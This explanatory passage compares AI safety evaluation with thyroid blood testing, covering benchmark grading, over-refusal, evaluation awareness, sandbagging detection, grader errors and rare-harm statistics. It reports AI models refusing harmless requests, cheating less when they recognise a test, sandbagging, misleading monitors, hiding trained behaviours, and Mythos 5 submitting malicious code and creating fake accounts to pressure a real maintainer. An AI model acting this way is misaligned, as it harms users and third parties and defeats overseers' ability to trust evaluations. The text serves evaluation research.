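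The benchmark tests a system with prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. The system's score is the percentage of its replies that break the benchmark's rules. Every grade except the top one depends on that percentage divided by the percentage for a reference system based on the two best-scoring small open models.

| Grade | Rule-breaking replies |
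|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of all replies |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

The overall grade is a form of averaging, so it can hide failures concentrated in one category. Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its replies in every category, and another system receives 1,000 prompts in each of the 12 categories. If the second system breaks the rules in 240 replies, its overall rate is also 2%, which earns a grade of Good. But all 240 could be about indiscriminate weapons, in which case it would fail on 24% of the prompts in that category, 12 times the reference rate.

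Ghosh and colleagues also grade each hazard separately. In this example, the grade for weapons would be Poor, but a buyer who read only the overall grade would not see that. They intend the hazard grades for experts, partly because different uses carry different risks.

The grades are also less precise than they look. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the automated evaluator to miss as few bad replies as possible, so it marks many acceptable ones as bad. The reference system's score has the same bias, which offsets much of the effect, but a system's margin of error can still span more than one grade.

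Two models can have the same overall score but different strengths. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine areas. Claude 3.5 and Phi-4, both older models now, each scored 75.1 overall. Claude 3.5 was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals (70.5 against 56.8), while Phi-4 was better at answering harmless requests (86.3 against 67.2). A company building a chatbot for the public could reasonably choose Claude 3.5, and one building a tool for its own doctors could reasonably choose Phi-4.

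Deniz and colleagues then weighted the areas for six kinds of user, such as healthcare providers and programmers. When they switched from one kind of user to another, 27% of pairwise rankings among the top 15 models reversed, and GPT-4o moved by as much as 13 places. Broad tiers were more stable when the researchers tried 10,000 random sets of weights. A single score may therefore be enough to rule out the weakest models, but it is a poor way to choose among the best.

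Even the score for one area can be an average of very different results. On jailbreak tests, the gap between a model's best and worst category averaged 47 points.

In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) argues that information is lost even earlier, when a grader marks a reply pass or fail. A refusal might mean that the model recognised a danger, misread a harmless request, or could not do the task. In a small pilot, he judged task success and policy compliance separately. Of 54 replies, 46 complied with policy but only 36 fully completed the task, so at least 10 complied without fully succeeding, which a single pass mark would have hidden.

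### Refusing the wrong requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, because it resembles a harmful one. AILuminate's score counts only rule-breaking replies, so a useless system that refused everything would earn a grade of Excellent.

Adding a test of harmless requests helps, but averaging can hide its result. If a battery has five tests that reward refusal and one that penalises it, a model that refuses everything averages 83, with 100 on each of the five and 0 on the sixth. It is easy to assemble such a battery by accident, because most of the benchmarks in the earlier factor analysis tested refusal of harmful requests.

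The two invented models show why no fixed weighting will suit everyone. Model A refuses 84% of harmful requests and 14% of harmless ones, so it is six times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one. Model B refuses 99% of harmful requests and 48% of harmless ones, so it is only about twice as likely. In medical testing terms, A's refusals have a likelihood ratio of 6 and B's about 2.

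Suppose each model receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. On average, A answers 1.6 of the harmful requests and refuses 139 of the harmless ones, while B answers 0.1 and refuses 475. B therefore refuses about 225 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. That would be a very bad trade-off if the harmful answers were rude jokes, but probably a good one if they were usable instructions for a biological weapon. Reporting the two rates separately lets the buyer make this choice, which an average score hides.

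Deniz and colleagues found that models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to answer fewer harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39. For general safety alignment, the correlation was −0.22. These correlations seem too weak to support their claim that a "safety tax" forces developers to choose between protection and usefulness. Resistance to jailbreaks explains only about 15% of the variation in how models score on answering harmless requests, and GPT-5 did well on both, scoring 90.2 for resisting jailbreaks and 87.9 for answering harmless requests.

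A developer that only makes a model more cautious faces a trade-off, because the model will refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Similarly, a laboratory that lowers its upper limit for TSH catches more disease but also produces more false alarms. A laboratory can reduce both kinds of error by using a better test, as can a developer by training a model to recognise harmful requests more accurately. To tell whether a new version of a model is more accurate or only more cautious, an evaluator needs each version's refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests.

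## Checking whether a result can be trusted

Any method of combining results assumes that each result is roughly right. If a wrong result looks odd beside the others, a doctor has a reason to check it. An error is harder to notice when it distorts two tests at once and produces the usual pattern of a common disease.

### How biotin imitates an overactive thyroid

Suppose a woman with a healthy thyroid takes 10 milligrams of biotin a day for her hair, a few hundred times the recommended intake. Her blood test shows a low TSH and a high free T4, which together normally mean overt hyperthyroidism.

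Many analysers use biotin as a kind of glue, because it sticks very tightly to a protein called streptavidin. Such an analyser measures TSH in four steps:

1. It mixes the blood with two kinds of antibody that grip TSH at different points. One kind carries biotin, and the other carries a label that can give off light.
2. Each TSH molecule becomes the filling of a sandwich, with an antibody on either side.
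3. Small beads covered in streptavidin catch the biotin, and the rest of the sandwich with it.
4. The analyser washes away everything the beads have not caught and measures the light from what remains. More light means more TSH.

The woman's blood also contains biotin from her supplement, which takes up places on the beads. Many of the sandwiches then can't attach and are washed away, so the analyser detects less light and reports a TSH level that is too low.

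T4 is too small for two antibodies to bind at once, so in the free T4 test the patient's T4 competes with a biotin-carrying form of T4 from the test kit for a limited number of labelled antibodies. The more T4 the patient has, the fewer antibodies are left to bind the biotin-carrying form and reach the beads, so less light means more T4. The biotin supplement again keeps labelled antibodies off the beads, and the analyser reports a free T4 that is too high.

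Doctors have good reason to suspect interference when thyroid results conflict, but these two results agree. Repeating the tests on the same analyser will give much the same results. A third test may also agree, because some tests for the antibodies that cause Graves' disease, the most common cause of an overactive thyroid, also use biotin in a competitive design.

A shared source of error can make agreement between two tests much weaker evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 10,000 people have overt hyperthyroidism, and that TSH and free T4 both detect all of them. Each test also wrongly suggests the disease in 1% of healthy people. If those errors are independent, only about one healthy person will have two false results, so almost everyone with two abnormal results has the disease. Now suppose that 50 of the healthy people take enough biotin to make both tests falsely suggest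 the disease. About 51 healthy people will then have two false results, so only about half of the people with two abnormal results have the disease.

Agreement between two test results is weak evidence that they are correct if the same fault could have produced both. In this example, asking the patient about supplements would help the doctor more than running another blood test on the same machine.

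Biotin can also hide disease. If a woman with a failing thyroid takes a biotin supplement, the test can underestimate her high TSH and overestimate her low free T4, so that both look normal.

### Other errors and how laboratories find them

Van Uytfanghe and colleagues list the main causes of false thyroid results, including these five:

| Cause | Usual error | Laboratory's check |
|---|---|---|
| Biotin | TSH low, free T4 high | Ask the patient to stop taking it, then test a new sample |
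| Antibodies that stick to the assay's own antibodies | TSH high or low | Add a reagent that blocks them, dilute the sample, or use an assay with different antibodies |
| Antibodies that stick to TSH | TSH high | Remove antibodies from the sample and measure again |
| Antibodies that stick to T4 | Free T4 high | Use a method that separates out the free T4 first |
| Heparin, a drug that prevents clots | Free T4 high | Take the sample before a dose and analyse it immediately |

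An antibody in the patient's blood that binds the assay's own two antibodies can link them with no TSH between them, which raises the result, or keep them from both binding TSH, which lowers it. Such antibodies affect roughly 0.4% of TSH tests, depending on the assay. Antibodies to TSH itself are rarer, and the estimate of 0.17% is based on about three cases in a study of 1,794 women. Antibodies to T4 occur in 1.8% of people but seldom interfere with a test.

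In severe illness, an accurate thyroid test can still lead to the wrong conclusion, because T3 falls, and TSH may fall too, even when the thyroid gland is healthy. Steroids and dopamine can also suppress TSH. But lithium can slow the gland itself, so a high TSH in someone who takes it may reflect a real thyroid problem.

A new analyser can also change a patient's result. In a 2017 comparison of assays from 13 manufacturers, results for both TSH and free T4 differed by up to 50%. Van Uytfanghe and colleagues warn that laboratories may change analysers and reference intervals without telling doctors.

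Diluting the sample is a useful check because the measured hormone level should fall in proportion. If TSH measures 12 mU/L, it should measure 3 mU/L after a fourfold dilution. If it measures 1 instead, something other than TSH probably produced part of the original signal. A result of 3 is less informative, because some interfering antibodies also dilute in proportion.

A second method helps only if it lacks the suspected weakness. Two analysers from different manufacturers may both use biotin, for example. For free T4, a specialist laboratory can use equilibrium dialysis, in which free hormone passes through a membrane that holds back the carrier proteins. This avoids most interference from antibodies, but drugs that push T4 off its carrier proteins can still distort the result.

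People run these checks only when they already doubt the result. The best reason for doubt is that the result doesn't fit the patient, such as when a calm woman with a slow pulse has results that suggest severe hyperthyroidism. Request forms tend to leave out symptoms and drugs, so the laboratory often cannot notice the mismatch and the doctor has to point it out.

### Models that recognise a test

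A laboratory can divide a blood sample in two, send one half elsewhere, and expect both halves to have the same TSH level, because the sample does not respond to being tested. A patient may respond, for example by taking neglected tablets just before an appointment, but her blood does not react differently to a routine test and a confirmatory one. An AI model, however, may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, and may also recognise the second test that evaluators use to check the first.

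Anthropic looks for this evaluation awareness in its automated audits, using tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a specific choice it made. According to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

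As cheema objects, the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap, since a model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might behave worse because it thinks no real person can get hurt.

Evaluators can measure how a model's knowledge of a test affects its result by changing only what the model knows about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, using a task that gave models a chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The drop for Fable 5.2 may be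 smaller elsewhere, because the experiment used one task and the line that seemed most likely to have an effect, and peralice calls the work tentative. Still, a single test on this task could have given a very different impression of Fable 5.2 depending on whether the prompt included that line.

Evaluators can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied this in several versions of Claude. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that a preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but that both could tell tests from real use when asked.

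Evaluation awareness can affect a whole battery, as biotin affects a thyroid panel. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its scores for honesty, refusals and obedience to instructions may all improve together, and ten good results may provide little more evidence than one. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai raise a similar question about the techniques developers use to make AI safe. Developers increasingly combine several because none is reliable alone, but this helps much less if they all fail under the same conditions.

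AI evaluation has no close equivalent to stopping the supplement and repeating the test. Developers can make a test more realistic, or dampen the internal activity that seems to represent the model's recognition of a test. But they can't be sure that they have removed all of the model's awareness of being tested, or that they have changed nothing else.

### An improvement with two explanations

In July 2026, AISI discovered that models had taken unauthorised action against real people during its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. This caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned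 actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to general-release models were off.

AISI then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Three later Claude models did so in at most 1% of runs. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

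The later Claude models may be better behaved, or they may be better at recognising when they are being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. How often a model mentions a test also does not show how often it recognises one. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time.

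Suppose that Opus 5 behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test and otherwise behaved just like Mythos 5. For recognition to explain the whole drop in the rate from 60% to 1%, Opus 5 would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs. That seems high, but the researchers cannot rule it out, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The models' stated reasons for holding back are some evidence that the improvement is real. The later Claude models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5, when it did not attack, mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 also mostly cited practical obstacles, so its 0% rate may reflect limited ability more than restraint. But a model that suspects it is being tested may give the reasons it expects evaluators to approve of.

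A second experiment is more concerning. Järviniemi and colleagues cut off the record of the original incident just before the attack and had different models continue from there in a simulation. They varied the evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which had almost never attacked in the 100 scenarios, often continued the attack here, even in conditions where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never did. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the models in the second were taking over a plan already under way, which may have made an attack more likely. Still, the second experiment shows that the low attack rates in the first don't hold in every situation.

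Asking a model direct questions was a poor substitute for observing its behavior. When Mythos 5 had the strongest evidence that the maintainer was real, it usually answered the question about harm correctly but still attacked in every run. When it was also explicitly told not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

For GPT-6 Astra, the test may instead overstate misconduct. In 89% of runs, the model correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have behaved better if it had believed they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence, even when a model says it is in a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 said that its targets were simulated, but they were real people.

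### Spotting sandbagging from the pattern of answers

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test or behaving differently during it. A model might hide a dangerous skill or refuse requests it would normally answer. The pattern of individual answers can reveal sandbagging even when the total score looks normal.

A person-fit statistic measures how well that pattern matches what evaluators would expect from a model with the same overall level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took the difficulty of each question from their study of 192 models and used a statistic called l_z. For each question, let P be the model's expected chance of passing, and let x be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Then

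l = sum of [x × ln(P) + (1 − x) × ln(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected value of l) ÷ standard deviation of l

A strongly negative l_z means the answers are surprising. In an invented example, two models take a test with five easy questions and five hard ones. Each model is expected to have a 90% chance of passing each easy question and a 10% chance of passing each hard one.

| | Easy questions passed | Hard questions passed | Total | l_z |
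|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Model D | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3.2 |

Both models pass five of the ten questions, but D's pattern is 6,561 times less likely than C's. D failed questions that a model at its level should pass and passed ones it should fail.

To test the method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models had to do this on every question. Others had to sandbag selectively, either in their weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The questions came from HarmBench, where a model passes by refusing a harmful request. A model that sandbagged selectively might therefore refuse a subtle request it would normally answer, but still answer a cruder one outside that category or without the trigger phrase.

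The researchers set the cutoff so that the test would flag 10% of ordinary models. At that cutoff, it caught 80% to 100% of selective sandbagging, depending on the instructions. It caught only 35% of uniform sandbagging, because a model that becomes more cautious on every question looks much like a naturally cautious one.

Comparing the model's results with its own earlier ones worked better for uniform sandbagging. A 40-question test caught 84% of those cases by showing that the model had become much more cautious than before. Together, the two methods caught 94–97% of all sandbagging, although using both will also produce more false alarms. The comparison requires a result from before the model began sandbagging, which evaluators won't have if it has sandbagged from the start.

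A flag is a reason to investigate, but it is far from proof. If one model in 20 were sandbagging selectively, only about a third of the flagged models would be doing so, as with the abnormal results in the first thyroid example.

The detection rates also come from models instructed to be cautious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models that had learned to sandbag through training, and they say they have not shown that the methods would catch a model trained specifically to avoid detection. They did not test models hiding a dangerous skill either, so the 80% figure does not apply to evaluations of biology or cybersecurity.

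### Memorised questions and mistaken graders

A model may have seen test questions during training, because many benchmarks are public and developers collect text from the internet. It can then score well from memory. On a safety test, it might refuse a harmful request in the wording it has seen but answer the same request when it is reworded. Evaluators can check for this by keeping some questions private or rewording public ones, much as a laboratory can recheck a thyroid result with an assay that uses different antibodies.

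Person-fit statistics, which examiners use to look for cheating, might expose a model that has memorised a few hard questions, but not one that has memorised the whole test, because it would simply look very able. They would also fail if most models in the reference group had seen the same hard questions, because those questions would then look easy.

Even if the model's answers are typical of its behaviour, the grader may misjudge them. AI models do much of the grading, and people do not always notice whether the grader or the model being tested is wrong. When peralice looked through the attempts that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to have a bug, and a reviewer who read nothing else would have overturned its result. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The model had said that its solutions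 used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference was material.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an earlier incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. If the reasoning has misled both the model and the monitor, their agreement adds no more confidence than agreement between two thyroid tests that are both subject to biotin interference.

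Automated searches can also miss relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent that gathered the transcripts had missed a set containing a fourth. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR.

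Anthropic then ran a much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Any incidents it missed might also differ from the known ones, for example by leaving fewer signs of internet access. People could look for them by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the scan cleared, including some that never reached Claude for review.

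## Working out what a normal result rules out

Even when a doctor trusts a normal result, what it rules out depends on the disease she suspects. A normal TSH can almost exclude one kind of hypothyroidism while hardly changing the probability of another.

### One normal TSH, two questions

Take a tired woman with a normal TSH, whose doctor had put the chance of primary hypothyroidism (failure of the thyroid gland itself) at 5%. That starting figure is only an illustration, but there are published figures for the accuracy of the test. USPSTF's *Thyroid Disease* (2004), a statement by the US Preventive Services Task Force, gives TSH a sensitivity above 98% and a specificity above 92% in patients referred to specialist clinics. The likelihood ratio of a normal result is therefore about

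(1 − 0.98) ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.022.

Her odds of having the disease fall from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 870, a probability of 0.1%.

The accuracy figures are not very reliable. They come from a 1990 textbook, and the task force has since replaced the statement. Patients referred to a specialist probably have more obvious disease, which is easier to detect. The task force also points out that doctors often treat TSH as the "gold standard" for thyroid function, so a study of its accuracy partly compares the test with itself. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, because even if the sensitivity were only 90%, her probability of disease would still be about 0.6%.

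For a man with a pituitary tumour that releases no hormones, 30% is a fair starting estimate of the chance of central hypothyroidism. According to *Non-functioning pituitary adenomas*, 18–43% of such patients have the disease before surgery. In *Clinical and hormonal characteristics of central hypothyroidism at diagnosis and during follow-up*, Alexopoulou, Beguin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the records of 108 patients with the disease. TSH was low in 8%, high in 8% and normal in 84%. Even if the man's doctor treated any abnormal TSH as a warning, the sensitivity would be only 16%. If TSH is normal in 95% of similar patients without the disease, a normal result has a likelihood ratio of 0.84 ÷ 0.95, or 0.88.

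| Question | Probability before the test | Likelihood ratio of a normal TSH | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary hypothyroidism in a tired patient | 5% | 0.022 | 0.1% |
| Central hypothyroidism in a patient with a pituitary tumour | 30% | 0.88 | 27% |
| Central hypothyroidism in someone with no sign of pituitary disease | 1 in 50,000 | 0.88 | 1 in 57,000 |

The tired woman can also stop worrying about central hypothyroidism, but almost entirely because she was very unlikely to have it even before her TSH test. Likewise, an AI developer's confidence that a model isn't misaligned comes only partly from the model's test results.

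Free T4 would be a more useful test for the man. It was normal in 28% of Alexopoulou and colleagues' patients, so with the same 95% assumption, a normal result would lower his probability from 30% to about 11%. The true figure is probably higher, because doctors rely on free T4 to diagnose the disease, so patients whose free T4 is normal are less likely to be included in a study of diagnosed cases.

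### The likelihood ratio of a clean benchmark

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies from a model. Suppose that a model gives harmful replies to a certain kind of request either at an unacceptable rate, p₁, or at an acceptable rate, p₀. If the rate is p₁, each prompt has a 1 − p₁ chance of producing a harmless reply. If the prompts are independent, the chance that all n replies are harmless is (1 − p₁)ⁿ. For the acceptable model it is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. As with TSH, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is the first chance divided by the second:

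[(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

AdvBench, one of the refusal benchmarks in the earlier factor analysis, has 520 prompts. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable rate, because 50% is the reduction most often claimed in safety reports. The table adds an illustrative starting probability of 50% that the model is unacceptable.

| Unacceptable rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes cleanly | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability that the model is unacceptable, after a clean result |
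|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 49% |

A run of 520 clean replies is strong evidence against a harm that occurs once in 100 replies. If the harm occurs once in 1,000, the same result is only slightly better evidence than a normal TSH is against central hypothyroidism. A developer could report "no harmful outputs in 520 prompts" in either case.

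Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful reply, and finds that when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, the clean result is stronger evidence for the acceptable rate by a factor of 1.4. One harmful reply is still evidence for the acceptable rate, because a model with that rate would give between two and three harmful replies to 520 prompts, while a model with the unacceptable rate would give about five.

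That comparison makes sense only when some rate of harm is acceptable. If the question is whether a model can write working instructions for a nerve agent at all, no number of refusals can rule it out, because a single confirmed example would be enough to show that it can.

### The rule of three

A developer may not have two particular rates in mind. It can ask instead how high the true rate could be without making a clean result surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so the developer solves

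(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The answer is therefore roughly

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58%, and the exact answer is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

The 520 clean replies put the rate below 0.57%, but they do not rule out a rate of 0.1%, and a model with that rate passes 59% of the time. The limit also does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%. To get that kind of probability, the developer would need a pretest probability, as the doctor does.

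A limit of 0.57% may also allow many harmful replies on a busy service. If the service received a million requests of the tested kind a day, the model could give 5,700 harmful replies a day without exceeding the limit.

### Why rare harms cost more to rule out

A harm that is half as common takes twice as many prompts to test for. The middle column below shows how many clean replies are needed before a model with the given rate of harm would have less than a 5% chance of passing. The last column shows the number needed for a likelihood ratio of 0.01.

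| Rate of harm | Clean replies for a 5% chance of passing | Clean replies for a likelihood ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

Under Kaur's rule, releasing a model makes sense only if the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to L, where L is the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from delaying a safe one. If the odds start even and L is 100, a clean result must reduce the odds more than a hundredfold, which requires a likelihood ratio below 0.01. This is a fairly mild case, since L could be in the millions for a catastrophe.

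The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for the first row but not for any row below it. The lower rows include the harms that matter most. A developer can tolerate a small rate of rude replies, so a test that rules out only large rates is good enough for rudeness, but the developer needs to rule out even a tiny rate of usable help with a biological weapon.

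Kaur concludes that for rare enough harms, evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The cutoff assumes that no one can run more than 100,000 independent trials. With that limit, a clean benchmark can't even halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

The ceiling of 100,000 looks low for tests that a computer both runs and grades. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. But raising the ceiling tenfold only moves the boundary to 1 in 700,000, and prompts that one model writes from one set of instructions may be too similar to count as 100,000 separate trials.

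### How far the arithmetic can be trusted

Some of Kaur's assumptions hardly matter. If the acceptable rate were zero instead of half the unacceptable rate, the developer would need about half as many prompts for the same likelihood ratio, which is a small change when the shortfall is a hundredfold.

Independence matters more. Benchmark writers often produce many versions of one request, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

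1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between replies within a family. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1.9, so 520 prompts are worth about 274 and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation for a count of zero. A fuller calculation, which builds the correlation into the probabilities (the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends), gives about 0.8%. If every family behaved as a single prompt, the limit would be 5.6%.

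Kaur suggests estimating the correlation from the test itself, or using an upper bound. If every reply passed, the developer can't estimate it from the pass/fail results alone, because there are no failures to check for clustering. To get an estimate, the developer would have to use the correlation from an older model that failed some of the prompts, and assume that it still applies.

What a normal result rules out also depends on whether the developer counts prompts or replies. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. The card reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful behaviour but not the share of replies that are harmful, which is closer to what users would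 experience.

Checking only one reply to each prompt can miss prompts that sometimes produce harmful replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models for *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

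An automated judge graded these replies. With this many replies, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than that, but some of the 74% may still be its mistakes. Judges can also miss harmful replies. If a judge misses half of them, 520 replies graded clean exclude only rates above about 1.1%.

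The weakest assumption is that the test prompts represent real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real messages from a public chat service. The benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 for similarity to one another, but less than 0.06 for similarity to the real messages. Without a link between test prompts and real use, a clean result places no limit on the rate of harm in use. The mismatch can make a clean result overstate or understate the risk. Ordinary users seldom ask for anything dangerous, so the overall rate of harm in use is probably far below the benchmark's. But a determined attacker will try approaches that the benchmark's writers never thought of, and Kaur had no collection of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks.

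### Measuring a rare harm without waiting for it

A pass doesn't show how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful reply. Two prompts may both produce harmless replies in a test even if the chance of a harmful reply is 1% for one and one in a billion for the other. Several research groups have found ways to estimate these chances without waiting for the harm to occur, which softens Kaur's conclusion about rare harms.

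Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating how often rare events happen. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful replies. They collect those replies and work out how much less likely the original model is to produce each one. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those replies, the original's rate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many for the same accuracy.

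This method works for one prompt at a time and requires access to the model's internals. The estimate also tends to be too low if the original model can cause harm in ways that the unsafe version rarely does. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocuous rewording of a request can change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the chance for another.

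Jones and colleagues account for differences in risk between prompts. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing the harmful behaviour, take the ten riskiest, and fit a line showing how the highest chance grows with the number of prompts. They then extend the line to forecast the highest chance among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were too low about a third of the time. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so its forecasts don't cover new kinds of attack.

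Both methods use the model's own probabilities, which outside evaluators often can't see. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses only the model's replies. It finds prompts that cause moderately bad behaviour, searches among those for prompts that cause worse behaviour, and multiplies the probabilities from each step. Four steps that each keep the worst tenth would reach a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method worked on 12 models, including two frontier models, but the behaviour tested was excessive use of computing resources, which comes in degrees. The method would be harder to apply to a harm that gives no partial signs.

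### Checking that a test can find the problem

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows how often the test would catch a bad model. A laboratory can check an analyser with a sample known to be high in TSH. The AI version of this positive control is a model known to have the dangerous ability or hidden flaw.

Kaur replaces the two rates of harm with the chance that a test procedure finds a problem in a bad model (q₁) and the chance that it reports one in an acceptable model (q₀). If a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed attack has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 4,400 clean replies on a benchmark to get evidence that strong. But a high success rate for the attackers doesn't prove that the test is good, because if they would also succeed against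 85% of acceptable models, a failed attack has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which is much weaker evidence.

These figures are invented. Kaur counts 100 messages from one expert, each building on the last reply, as a single trial. A second trial requires somebody else to start from the beginning.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a large set of positive controls. They trained 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or flattering the user, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator then examined each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong. One of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

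Suppose a developer had a 10% suspicion of a hidden flaw and ran the better audit. In the best case, where the audit never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would have a likelihood ratio of 0.42 and would lower the suspicion to about 4.5%. The 58% doesn't show how often the audit would wrongly flag a model, because the investigator had to make ten guesses about every model and would have made ten about a healthy one too.

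The detection rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when they had trained the model on documents describing the behaviour. When they had trained it on examples of the behaviour and used the stronger method to stop it confessing, the tool's advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared. A real flaw would arise unplanned, so it is hard to say which rate would apply. The true rate could be lower still if the model recognises the test, as Kaur acknowledges.

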